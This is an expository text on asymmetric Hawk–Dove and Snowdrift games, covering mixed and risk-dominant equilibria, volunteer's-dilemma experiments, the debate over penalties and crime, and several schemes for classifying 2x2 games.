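| | B shovels | B stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **A shovels** | 3.24, 3.24 | −0.38, 5 |
| **A stays in the car** | 5, 2.38 | 0, 0 |

Staying in the car is dominant for A, because clearing the road alone would take more effort than getting home is worth. Once we delete A's top row, B gets 2.38 from shoveling and 0 from staying in the car, so B shovels. This is a PD–Snowdrift game with a single equilibrium, in which B clears the road alone.

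A had a dominant strategy in the fight because it was strong, but here it has one because it is bad at shovelling, and being bad at it leaves A better off. If A's cost of shovelling fell below 5, the game would become an ordinary Snowdrift game, and A might end up shovelling.

How the drivers divide the work matters, just as the division of the prize did. Suppose that A's cost rises to 12. If each driver cleared half the road, A would bear a cost of 6 for a benefit of 5, which gives A the Deadlock ordering. Under the fair division, A's cost would be only about 2.15, so A would still have the PD ordering. Either way, staying in the car is dominant for A, and B still shovels.

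These predictions assume that each driver can choose a move to suit their own cost. In McAvoy and Hauert's simulations, 500 players occupied fixed places in a network, each with three neighbours and a cost set by its place. When a player died, a neighbour's offspring took over the place, inheriting its parent's move but not its parent's cost. When half the places had the high cost and half the low one, the rate at which cooperation changed was the average of the rates in an all-Snowdrift and an all-PD population. Players did not sort themselves into low-cost shovellers and high-cost free riders, because the model had no strategy of shovelling only when the cost was low.

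### Called Bluff and Bully

The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing named these unequal games in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), long before Hall and colleagues classified them. They called the PD–Snowdrift game Called Bluff and the Deadlock–Snowdrift game Bully. In both games, one state would rather fight than give in, while the other would rather give in. In Bully, the stronger state would also rather fight than compromise.

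The Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 shows how hard it is to tell them apart. In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, which it had administered for thirty years under nominal Turkish sovereignty. Serbia wanted the territory for itself, and Russia supported its demand for compensation. Austria-Hungary insisted that both accept the annexation and prepared to invade Serbia. Germany also put pressure on Russia, which gave way. Serbia then had to follow, and the invasion did not take place.

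If Austria-Hungary is A and Russia is B, this outcome is the equilibrium in which A plays Hawk and B plays Dove. Called Bluff and Bully both have this as their only equilibrium, so we can't tell from the outcome which game the two powers were playing. For that, we would need to know whether Vienna would have preferred a compromise to a war.

The outcome is also weak evidence about Russia's payoff ordering. In July 1914 Russia again had to choose between abandoning Serbia and risking war with Austria-Hungary, and this time it mobilised. Someone could give Russia the Snowdrift ordering in 1909 because it yielded, and the PD ordering in 1914 because it did not. The model would then fit both crises without explaining them. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, notes that a model of a past event can't be credited with predicting it, because the modeller already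 knows the result, but sees some use in such models for organising an account of each side's decisions.

The objection is weaker if the payoff ordering rests on evidence from before the decision. In 1909 the Russian army had not yet recovered from its defeat by Japan four years earlier. By 1914 Russia had been rearming and had a firm promise of French support. Both changes would raise its expected payoff from fighting, whatever it then did. *The Deterrence Project* recounts that Snyder and Diesing drew on sixteen case studies, some as long as books, so they had room for evidence of this kind.

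Other researchers have set payoffs by interviewing people. O'Neill mentions a study of the Cyprus conflict for which the researcher interviewed Greek students but was unable to talk to Turkish ones. Interviews avoid the circularity, but students may not rank the outcomes as their governments do.

A second complaint is that in a payoff table both sides move at the same time, whereas crises unfold step by step. O'Neill finds that many of Snyder and Diesing's cases make more sense if the moves come in sequence. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, describe the same mismatch in much of the early work on international conflict. The order of moves matters a great deal in a Snowdrift game, where whoever moves first can play Hawk and leave the other to yield. It matters less in Called Bluff and Bully, where it doesn't change the result as long as each side knows how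 the other ranks the outcomes. If A moves first, it plays Hawk and B yields. If B moves first, it yields because it knows that A will answer any move with Hawk.

The name Called Bluff suggests that the animals often don't know each other's payoffs. If B were sure that A would rather fight than give in, it would have no reason to bluff. Suppose B thinks A might back down, and that a fight would give B −0.3. Playing Hawk gets B the whole prize, worth 1, if A backs down and −0.3 if A stands firm. Playing Dove gets it half the prize if A backs down and nothing otherwise. Hawk is better for B if it thinks the chance that A will back down is above 3/8. B can therefore be right to bluff even when it thinks A will probably stand firm. If A does stand firm, B has to back down if it still can, or fight at an expected loss.

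## Two fighters who both lose from fighting, one more than the other

When the stronger animal would also lose by fighting, strength alone no longer settles the contest. With a winner's cost of 0.1 and a loser's cost of 1.2, this happens whenever the stronger animal, A, wins less than about 57% of fights. Both animals then have the Snowdrift ordering. As in the contest between equals, either may take the whole prize in equilibrium, or both may randomise, though no longer at the same rate.

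### The stronger animal yields more often

As at the snowdrift, each player's payoffs determine how often the other must cooperate. If B plays Dove with probability d, A expects d + (1 − d)μA from Hawk and d/2 from Dove. Because μA is negative, these are equal when

d = 2|μA|/(1 + 2|μA|)

B's probability of playing Dove therefore depends only on A's loss from a fight. Similarly, A must play Dove with probability 2|μB|/(1 + 2|μB|).

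Let A win 55% of fights, with the same costs as before. Then μA = −0.045 and μB = −0.255. A plays Dove with probability 0.51/1.51, or about 34%, and B with probability 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. Each animal's expected payoff is half the probability that its opponent plays Dove, so A gets about 0.041 and B about 0.169. They fight 61% of the time, while B takes the prize unopposed 31% of the time and A does so 5% of the time.

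The stronger animal, A, backs down more often and earns less than B. B has more to lose from a fight and will risk one only if A backs down fairly often. A has so little to lose that it would always play Hawk unless B almost never backed down.

The effect grows as A gets stronger:

| A's chance of winning | A plays Dove | B plays Dove | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 23% | 0.115 | 0.115 |
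| 52% | 28% | 18% | 0.089 | 0.139 |
| 55% | 34% | 8% | 0.041 | 0.169 |
| 57% | 37% | 1% | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 58% (PD–Snowdrift) | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

A gets almost nothing just below the boundary at 57.1% and everything just above it. It is hard to believe that a tiny gain in strength would have this effect on real animals. Selten's theorem gives another reason for doubt, because if the animals can tell which of them is stronger, they have distinct roles, and an evolutionarily stable strategy cannot randomise.

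### A slip in the printed formula

Hall and colleagues print the mixed equilibrium with the two losses swapped. In their version, A plays Dove with probability 2|μA|/(1 + 2|μA|) and B with probability 2|μB|/(1 + 2|μB|), so each animal's behaviour depends on its own loss. If A wins 55% of fights, A would play Dove 8% of the time and B 34%.

These strategies are not an equilibrium. If B plays Dove 34% of the time, A gets about 0.31 from Hawk and 0.17 from Dove, so A does better by always playing Hawk. If A plays Dove 8% of the time, B gets about −0.15 from Hawk and 0.04 from Dove, so B does better by always playing Dove. If both followed the printed formula, B would average −0.09, although it could avoid any loss by always playing Dove.

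The slip is easy to miss because the printed version makes the stronger animal more aggressive, as one would expect. It has no effect when the animals are equally strong, because their losses are then the same, and it doesn't change the classification of the games or their pure equilibria. But it also appears in "Mixed Nash", a strategy in Hall and colleagues' simulations, in which an animal in a Snowdrift game sets its chance of playing Dove according to its own loss.

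### Fines that change the police instead of the drivers

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether people behave as mixed equilibria predict when payoffs are unequal. Wittman (1985), in *Counter-intuitive results in game theory*, criticised the odd implications of these equilibria in two-player, two-move games. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, took the opposite view and applied these implications to public policy.

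In Tsebelis's examples, police respond to drivers' decisions about whether to speed, but the weather does not respond to a person's decision about whether to go out without an umbrella. Tsebelis calls treating the first kind of decision like the second the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In a game without a pure equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs changes only the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Heavier penalties therefore do not change the crime rate, but they reduce how often police enforce the law.

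In one example, speeding is worth 1 to a driver, who also pays a fine F if the police are patrolling. Patrolling lowers the police's payoff by 1, and catching a speeder raises it by 5. The driver is indifferent when the chance of a patrol is 1/F, and the police are indifferent when the chance of speeding is 1/5. If the fine rises from 4 to 8, the police patrol an eighth of the time instead of a quarter, and drivers speed as often as before.

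Critics accepted the arithmetic but disputed how widely it applies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) argue in *Crime and Punishment* that this depends on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. The result fails in a single population of equal animals. When fighting does more harm, Hawks become rarer, because the payoffs change for every animal and its opponents alike.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, call Tsebelis's result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and make two objections. First, it fails if the policy-maker moves first. In the example, police who could commit to patrolling slightly more than 1/F of the time would stop all speeding. A higher fine reduces the patrolling needed, so the police may become willing to do it. Second, when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the players choose among separate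 options and the change in payoffs is small enough. If the fine fell below 1, speeding would become the dominant strategy.

In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied with two more models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, penalties again affected the police and not the crime rate. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objected that in tax evasion the two sides' payoffs are not independent. If the police in the example kept the fines, a higher fine would make patrols more worthwhile, and drivers would speed less in equilibrium.

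Tsebelis's argument fits the police game better than the unequal Snowdrift game, because the police game has no pure equilibrium and the mixed one is the only candidate. Two animals in a Snowdrift game can avoid randomising if one always yields, and they can use their difference in strength to decide which.

### Who volunteers when the costs differ

An experimenter can test the mixed equilibrium directly by changing one player's payoffs and seeing whose behaviour changes. Diekmann (1993) did this in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, using a game in which everyone gets a benefit U if at least one player volunteers. Each volunteer loses K, even if others volunteer too. With two players, this is like a snowdrift game in which shovelling together doesn't reduce either player's work. R and S are therefore both U − K, so the payoffs don't quite have the Snowdrift ordering,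 but the best reply is still to volunteer only if the other player does not.

A player is indifferent when the other volunteers with probability 1 − K/U, where K is the player's own cost of volunteering. The player with the lower cost should therefore volunteer less often. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders see someone drowning, and only one of the three can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the two who cannot swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can.

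Diekmann recruited 328 students in the cafeteria of the University of Mannheim and assigned them at random to ten versions of the game, of which seven had two players. The benefit was always 100 points. The analysis covers the 301 students who correctly worked out the payoffs that would follow from their choices. In the two-player versions they chose as follows:

| Own cost | Other player's cost | Predicted to volunteer | Volunteered |
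|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |

In the first three rows, only the player's own cost changes. The mixed equilibrium predicts that this won't affect how often the player volunteers, but volunteering rose from 61% to 95% as the cost fell. When only the other player's cost fell, from 50 to 40 to 10, students volunteered less often, although the equilibrium predicts that they would volunteer more. In the last two rows, the predicted and observed rates are almost reversed.

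The students filled in questionnaires instead of playing against one another. Diekmann announced an exchange rate of 0.10 German marks per point, but the payments of 5 to 15 marks depended on which version of the game a student received. The results are also less clear for groups of five, where 30% of low-cost players and 56% of high-cost players volunteered. These figures match only the direction of the mixed-strategy prediction, and Diekmann suspects that the 56% is an outlier because earlier experiments had never found so little free-riding.

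Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, ran a version with real opponents and cash payments at Chuo University in Japan. One player's cost was always 200 yen and the other's 400, and the benefits varied. Fifteen pairs played each two-player version once:

| Low-cost player's benefit | High-cost player's benefit | Low-cost players who volunteered (predicted) | High-cost players who volunteered (predicted) |
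|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,000 | 80% (60%) | 40% (67%) |
| 600 | 600 | 87% (33%) | 13% (67%) |
| 350 | 600 | 33% (33%) | 47% (43%) |

Between the second and third rows, only the low-cost player's benefit changes. That player's predicted rate stays at 33%, but the number who volunteered fell from 13 of 15 to 5 of 15. Between the first two rows, only the high-cost player's benefit changes, and the number of high-cost volunteers fell from 6 to 2. The groups are small, but both changes are in the direction a player's own incentives would suggest. The third row matches the prediction closely, though the equilibrium does not explain the change from the second row.

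Healy and Pate, in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that people volunteered significantly less often when it cost them more. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the mixed equilibrium does not describe how two people with unequal payoffs behave. They do not settle the dispute about crime, because players in the volunteer's dilemma, as in the Snowdrift game, can also aim for pure equilibria.

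Kawagoe and colleagues compared several other explanations and found that a quantal response equilibrium best fit both their own data and Diekmann's. In this model, players choose the better move more often but not always, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. Each player responds in this way to the other's probabilities, which must be mutually consistent, as in a Nash equilibrium. A player's own payoffs directly affect their choices because they determine how much each mistake loses. With the middle set of benefits in the table, the fitted model predicts that 70% of low-cost players and 30% of high-cost players volunteer, which is much closer to the data than the Nash prediction. However, it fit only slightly better than a model in which players dislike inequality.

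### Risk dominance

If the animals are unlikely to randomise, we need to know which of the two pure equilibria to expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion called risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Each player would lose something by switching alone from an equilibrium, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger.

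If A plays Hawk and B plays Dove, A would lose 1/2 by switching to Dove, since it would get half the prize instead of all of it, and B would lose |μB| by switching to Hawk. The product of these losses is |μB|/2. With the roles reversed, A would lose |μA| by switching to Hawk and B would lose 1/2 by switching to Dove, so the product is |μA|/2. The weaker animal loses more from fighting, so the equilibrium in which the stronger plays Hawk always has the larger product and is therefore risk dominant. If A wins 55% of fights, the products are 0.1275 and 0.0225.

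The criterion makes sense if each animal is unsure what the other will do. A does better with Hawk if it thinks B is more than 8% likely to yield, whereas B must think A is more than 34% likely to yield. These thresholds are the probabilities from the mixed equilibrium. A needs less confidence that its opponent will yield, so it is more likely to escalate.

The same reasoning applies to the volunteer's dilemma. In any Snowdrift game, the larger the ratio of S − P (the gain from yielding to a defector) to T − R (the gain from exploiting a cooperator), the more confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before defecting. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the player with the smaller ratio defects. This is the stronger animal in a fight and the player with the higher cost relative to the benefit in the volunteer's dilemma. In the mixed equilibrium, however, that player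 always cooperates more often than the other.

Diekmann's two-player results support risk dominance in this respect, since the low-cost player volunteered more often in every unequal pair. The difference was 22 percentage points when the costs were 40 and 50, and more than 75 points when they were further apart. Strictly applied, the theory predicts 100 points in each case. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the mixed equilibrium for two identical players, because they have no basis for choosing between the pure ones, but it selects a pure equilibrium if their payoffs differ even slightly. Real players seem to respond gradually as the difference in payoffs grows.

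Risk dominance failed more clearly in an experiment by Kawagoe and colleagues. The risk-dominant equilibrium was always the one in which the low-cost player volunteered alone. That happened in 60% and 73% of pairs with the first two sets of benefits, but in only 13% with the third, where the high-cost player volunteered alone twice as often. The rate may have fallen because many low-cost players did not think volunteering worthwhile with the third set, when it cost them 200 yen and left a profit of only 150. The size of the products does not explain the drop, since the risk-dominant equilibrium's product was 1.5 times the other's with the third set and only 1.33 times with the first.

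Evolution can also favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose selection acts separately on what animals do when they are the stronger and when they are the weaker. Let hA and hB be the shares that play Hawk in each role. Hawk's advantage over Dove is then

- 1/2 − hB(1/2 + |μA|) for the stronger animals
- 1/2 − hA(1/2 + |μB|) for the weaker animals

If the same share of stronger and weaker animals play Hawk at the start, Hawk's advantage is larger among the stronger animals, because |μA| is smaller than |μB|. Hawk's share therefore grows faster, or shrinks more slowly, among the stronger animals and stays higher from then on. In the mixed equilibrium with A winning 55% of fights, 92% of the weaker animals play Hawk, compared with 66% of the stronger, so the population cannot settle there. It ends with the stronger animals escalating and the weaker ones yielding.

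### When the weaker animal takes the prize

The other pure equilibrium, in which the weaker animal escalates and the stronger gives way, remains possible. Biologists call this rule a paradoxical convention, and Maynard Smith and Parker discussed it in their 1976 paper on asymmetric contests. If every weaker animal plays Hawk, a stronger one that wins 55% of fights gets an average of −0.045 by fighting and 0 by yielding, so it does better to yield.

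A paradoxical convention in which the stronger animal yields is more fragile than its opposite, unlike the rule that owners yield to equally strong intruders. The stronger animal loses only 0.045 by fighting instead of yielding, and would gain by fighting if weaker animals backed down more than 8% of the time, whether by mistake or because they misjudged who was stronger. Under the ordinary convention, the weaker animal gains by fighting only if stronger animals back down more than 34% of the time.

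The paradoxical convention also fails once A wins more than 57.1% of fights, so a weaker animal would have to escalate with a 45% chance of winning but yield with a 40% chance. To follow this rule, it would have to judge its opponent's strength very accurately, whereas "escalate if stronger, yield if weaker" works at these costs for every pair.

In species with more dangerous fights, paradoxical conventions are possible across larger differences in strength. If losing costs 3 instead of 1.2, the stronger animal has the Snowdrift ordering as long as it wins less than about 77% of fights. But the weaker animal then risks a much larger loss if its opponent doesn't follow the convention. A difference in strength is therefore a good reason to expect the ordinary convention, but it doesn't rule out the paradoxical one.

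### Learners who respond differently to payoffs

Players who learn from experience may also end up at different equilibria because they learn in different ways. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, study two players with identical payoffs but unequal sensitivity to them. At each step, one randomly chosen player compares the current payoff with what the other move would have paid against the same opponent. If the other move would pay x more, the player switches with probability

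1/(1 + e^(−βx))

where β is the player's sensitivity. A player with β = 0 switches half the time whatever the payoffs. A player with a very high β almost always switches to a better move and almost never to a worse one.

Their Snowdrift example has T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.1 and P = 0, with sensitivities of 2 and 16. Two low-sensitivity players are in one of the pure equilibria 63% of the time, and two high-sensitivity players are in one 91% of the time. When the sensitivities differ, the less sensitive player does better. Solving the process for this case gives average payoffs of about 0.74 for that player and about 0.63 for the more sensitive one.

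The less sensitive player has the advantage because it is more likely to switch to defecting when it is the one cooperating. It would lose only 0.1 by switching, and it does so 45% of the time. Both players are then defecting, and the more sensitive one soon tends to give in. When the more sensitive player is the one cooperating, it switches only 17% of the time, so it is more likely to stay in the equilibrium that is worse for it.

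A stronger animal has a similar advantage for a different reason. It loses little by escalating against a Hawk, so it settles into yielding less easily. If both animals learn by this rule with β = 10 and A wins 55% of fights at the earlier costs, A takes the prize unopposed about 82% of the time and B about 11%. Unequal sensitivity can cancel that advantage. If A's sensitivity is 40 and B's is 4, B takes the prize unopposed 45% of the time and A 41%. The stronger animal is so sensitive to its small loss from fighting that it usually gives way, while the weaker one often escalates when it should not.

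Being less responsive to payoffs can therefore be an advantage in a Snowdrift game. To test whether evolution would favour it, Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve in a population that began with β = 0. In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, sensitivity kept rising because the more sensitive player is better at finding the dominant move. In the Snowdrift example, it rose at first because players who respond to payoffs spend less time outside the equilibria. It then stopped well below 6 because players with still higher sensitivity spent too much time yielding.

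## How other classifications sort the same games

A payoff ordering separates the Prisoner's Dilemma from Deadlock, although both games end in mutual defection. It also puts every Snowdrift game in one class, although equally matched animals may fight in 4% of their meetings in one Snowdrift game and 83% in another. Other researchers classify these games differently. Five games are enough to compare their schemes: Snowdrift, PD, Deadlock, PD–Snowdrift and Deadlock–Snowdrift.

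### Counting the games

Without ties, a player can rank the four cells of a table in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so two players have 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows only renames Row's moves, and swapping the columns only renames Column's, so each game appears in four of these tables and there are 576 / 4 = 144 different games.

The count falls again if we ignore which player is Row. Twelve of the 144 games are symmetric, and the other 132 form 66 mirror-image pairs, such as PD–Snowdrift and Snowdrift–PD. Counting each pair once gives 78 games, the number that Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified in 1966. If players can rank outcomes equally, the count rises to 726, according to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024).

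*TMGBench* (2024), a set of tests built on the 144 games, counts 108 with one pure equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none. These proportions follow from the players' best replies, which form 16 equally common patterns because each player makes two comparisons. Pangallo and colleagues sort the patterns into three classes. In 12 patterns at least one player has a dominant strategy, in two there are two pure equilibria, and in two the best replies form a cycle, as in Matching Pennies. Snowdrift has two pure equilibria. The other four games all fall into the first class, which is too broad to show whether the weaker animal fights.

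### A map of neighbouring games

David Robinson and David Goforth arranged the 144 games on a 12 × 12 map. Two games are neighbours if swapping two adjacent ranks (the lowest two, the middle two or the highest two) in one player's ranking turns one game into the other, so every game has six neighbours. The symmetric games lie on a diagonal, and opposite edges of the map join up. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) points out that this arrangement also orders the games by their number of dominant strategies and equilibria, and by how well the players' interests align.

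The route from Snowdrift to Deadlock takes four swaps, two for each player. The table includes a branch to Deadlock–Snowdrift:

| From | Swap | To | Do the equilibria change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | A's lowest two (S and P) | PD–Snowdrift | Yes |
| PD–Snowdrift | B's lowest two (S and P) | PD | Yes |
| PD | A's middle two (R and P) | Deadlock–PD | No |
| Deadlock–PD | B's middle two (R and P) | Deadlock | No |
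| PD–Snowdrift | A's middle two (R and P) | Deadlock–Snowdrift | No |

The map is useful because payoffs usually change gradually. A ranking changes only when one payoff overtakes the next, so a gradual change moves a game to a neighbour on the map. With a losing cost of 1.2, the game between unequal animals changed in this way as A grew stronger, from Snowdrift to PD–Snowdrift and then to Deadlock–Snowdrift.

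Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, uses the map to ask how people could turn a bad game into a better one. If both players come to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, R exceeds T, and this one swap per player turns Snowdrift into a Harmony game. A PD needs two swaps per player, because S must also exceed P.

Changing the payoffs for only one player is dangerous. If S overtakes P for only one player in a PD, the result is PD–Snowdrift. The other player then gets their best outcome and has no reason to support further change. Starting from Snowdrift, a player who alone comes to prefer mutual cooperation also does badly, because cooperating becomes dominant for that player and the other responds by defecting.

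Bruns names an unequal game by joining abbreviations for the two players' orderings, much like Hall and colleagues. PD–Snowdrift becomes PdCh, where Ch stands for Chicken, and keeps Snyder and Diesing's "Called Bluff" as its common name. "Bully" also appears on the map, in the row for Deadlock. The systematic names are useful because they also cover games that have no story attached to them.

Bruns also describes how the economists Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad used the map to choose 25 games that might fit climate negotiations. They assumed that both sides prefer mutual abatement to mutual pollution, and that each side's pollution harms the other. Only five orderings meet these conditions, and pairing them gives the 25 games. Snowdrift and PD are among the five, but the first condition excludes Deadlock. Excluding it is reasonable for finding which kind of agreement might work, but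 Wagner's question of whether the two sides have a common interest has to be answered first.

The map is the best of these schemes for someone who wants to change a game, because it shows which payoffs have to swap ranks. But every swap counts as one step on it, even though swapping A's two lowest payoffs in Snowdrift removes two equilibria and swapping a player's two middle payoffs in PD removes none. Bruns adds that Goforth and Robinson did not find a unified set of solutions in the map, partly because the best way to play a repeated game depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

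### Rapoport and Guyer's natural outcome

Rapoport and Guyer first worked out where they expected play to settle, which they called the natural outcome, and then asked whether a dissatisfied player could disturb it. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), by psychologists at the University of Haifa, sets out their procedure in four steps:

1. If both players have a dominant strategy, both use it.
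2. If only one does, that player uses it and the other makes the best reply.
3. If neither does and only one outcome is Pareto efficient, the players choose that outcome.
4. Otherwise, each player makes the maximin choice, the move whose worst payoff is higher.

Snowdrift reaches the fourth step. Neither player has a dominant strategy, and mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which only one player defects are all Pareto efficient. The worst payoff from cooperating is S, and the worst from defecting is P, which is lower. Both players therefore cooperate, although either would gain by defecting alone. Rapoport and Guyer put Snowdrift among the games with two equilibria, neither of which is the natural outcome. These are also called preemption games, because each player wants to be the first to leave the natural outcome.

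In PD and Deadlock, both players have a dominant strategy, and the natural outcome is mutual defection. Neither player gets T, but neither can do better by switching or threatening to switch, so both games are "strongly stable". Rapoport and Guyer still separate them, because mutual defection is Pareto efficient only in Deadlock. PD is the only strongly stable game of the 78 with an inefficient equilibrium.

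The two unequal games stop at the second step. A plays Hawk, B replies with Dove, and A takes the prize. A is satisfied and B is not, so the classification depends on what B can do about it. Let losing cost 0.6 and winning cost 0.1, as before:

| | PD–Snowdrift (A wins 70%) | Deadlock–Snowdrift (A wins 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff if B yields | 1 | 1 |
| A's payoff if they share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
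| A's payoff if they fight | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| A's payoff if A yields to a Hawk | 0 | 0 |
| B's payoff if they fight | −0.15 | −0.30 |

Suppose B threatens to play Hawk unless A switches to Dove. In the PD–Snowdrift game, A would get 0.5 by giving in and 0.45 by fighting, so A gives in if it believes the threat, which makes the game "threat-vulnerable". In the Deadlock–Snowdrift game, A prefers to fight, so the threat doesn't work.

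B could also play Hawk, hoping that A will back down. Rapoport and Guyer call a game "force-vulnerable" if this works. It fails in both games because A gets more from fighting on than from yielding. PD–Snowdrift is vulnerable to threats but not to force, while Deadlock–Snowdrift is vulnerable to neither and counts as stable. The games differ only in whether A ranks R above P, which doesn't affect either player's best replies.

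Threats don't apply in a single simultaneous round, and Rapoport and Guyer later applied these ideas to repeated games. Even there, "threat-vulnerable" can overstate B's power. If A stands firm and B is bluffing, A keeps the whole prize. With the payoffs in the table, A should give in only if it thinks B is more than 91% likely to carry out the threat. When A wins 73% of fights, that threshold rises to 99%, but the payoff ranking stays the same, so the category does too.

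The scheme is most useful when play has already settled and we want to know whether the losing side has any leverage, which we can learn from the payoff orderings but not from a list of equilibria. Böörs and colleagues also credit Rapoport and his co-authors with extensive experimental support for their categories, but find the rules too complicated to follow from any single principle.

### Ties, and players who expect to act alike

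The original procedure doesn't cover the 648 of the 726 games that contain ties. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* extends it by counting a move as dominant even if it only equals the other move against one of the opponent's choices. If only one player has a maximin choice, the other makes the best reply to it. If neither has one, they compare the best payoff from each move instead of the worst. If this also fails, the game has no natural outcome and goes into a new eleventh category.

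The extension covers equally matched animals whose fights cost exactly as much as the prize. Under it, Hawk counts as dominant, so the natural outcome is a fight. Both animals would do better by sharing, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the paper's definitions group this game with Snowdrift, among the games with several equilibria.

The natural outcome can also change abruptly. In this case, it is a fight when the cost is 1 and sharing when the cost is 1.1, because the worst payoff from playing Hawk falls from 0 to −0.05. In the mixed equilibrium at a cost of 1.1, the animals still fight most of the time.

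The psychologists also group their eleven categories into five larger ones. Snowdrift and PD–Snowdrift are both "non-stable", Deadlock and Deadlock–Snowdrift are both stable, and PD belongs to a small group of its own. They then add a second classification, based on how likely a player thinks it is that the opponent will make the same choice. If this probability is p, cooperating has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting has one of pP + (1 − p)T. In PD and Snowdrift, cooperating is better when

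p > (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)]

The threshold is 0.4 for the two drivers with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and 0.8 for the PD with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0. In Deadlock, defecting is better at every p, because P is above R and T is above S. The same is true for the stronger player in Deadlock–Snowdrift, so persuading that player that the two sides think alike would not give them a reason to cooperate.

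Under standard game theory, this reasoning fails for independent players because one player's switch to cooperation does not make the other switch too. The paper cites experiments in which the similarity rule predicted choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The rule is therefore more promising as a description of how people choose than as a guide to how they should choose.

### Sorting by best replies alone

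Peter Borm's 1987 classification compares a player's two moves against each of the opponent's moves, instead of ranking the outcomes. In each comparison, the player prefers one move, prefers the other or is indifferent. Each player makes two comparisons, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible patterns. Ignoring the names of the moves and players reduces these to 15 classes.

Four of the 15 classes involve no indifference, and the five games fall into three of these. PD and Deadlock share a class because both players have a dominant strategy. PD–Snowdrift and Deadlock–Snowdrift share another because only one player does. Snowdrift is in the same class as the Stag Hunt because renaming one hunter's moves turns the equilibria in which the hunters do the same thing into equilibria in which they do different things, as in Snowdrift.

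That renaming makes no difference when the players have separate roles, such as owner and intruder, but it does matter in a single population, where nobody is permanently player A or player B. Such a population settles at a stable mix of the two moves in Snowdrift, but in the Stag Hunt everyone ends up making the same move.

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, arrive at the same 15 classes by a different method and add a measure of distance between games. They remove everything from the payoffs that doesn't affect the equilibria, which leaves one angle for each player. In a symmetric game, the angle depends on the relative sizes of T − R and P − S.

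The bonus that turned the PD with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0 into a Deadlock changes neither difference, so the distance between those two games is zero. Lowering P from 1 to −2 instead turns the PD into a Snowdrift and changes each player's angle by about 72 degrees.

Marris and colleagues call the 15 classes fundamental and propose that they capture all the interesting strategic interactions in these games. That claim is hard to dispute for predicting a single round, and the classes also cover ties. But the classes don't show whether a treaty could help both players, as it could in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Deadlock.

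### Common interest and conflict

Böörs and colleagues wanted a scheme as simple as Borm's that would still separate PD from Deadlock. They start from a theorem that any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. In each cell of the common-interest game, both players receive the average of their two original payoffs. In the zero-sum game, each player receives their own original payoff minus that average.

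Here is the split, from Row's side, for Duffy and Feltovich's Chicken game and for the arms race in which both states prefer to arm:

| Outcome | Snowdrift: payoff | Common | Zero-sum | Deadlock: payoff | Common | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Row defects | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only Column defects | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
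| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three numbers describe the result. The first, c₁, is the change in the common part when one of two cooperators defects, and c₂ is the change when the other defects as well. (Neither has anything to do with the cost c.) The third, z, is what a defector gains in the zero-sum part. In symbols,

c₁ = (T + S)/2 − R

c₂ = P − (T + S)/2

z = (T − S)/2

Adding z to c₁ gives T − R, and adding z to c₂ gives P − S, so z, c₁ and c₂ also determine the best replies.

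In the Snowdrift game, c₁ = −1, c₂ = −6 and z = 3. The first defection lowers the common part by 1 but gains the defector 3, so the defector is better off. The second also gains the defector 3 but lowers the common part by 6, so the defector is worse off. In the Deadlock game, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5 and z is 1.5. Each defection benefits both the pair and the defector, so the two parts don't conflict.

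The PD version of the arms race has the same zero-sum part, with z = 1.5, but c₁ and c₂ are both −0.5. The incentive to arm outweighs the common interest. In general, c₁ + c₂ = P − R, which is negative in every PD and positive in every Deadlock.

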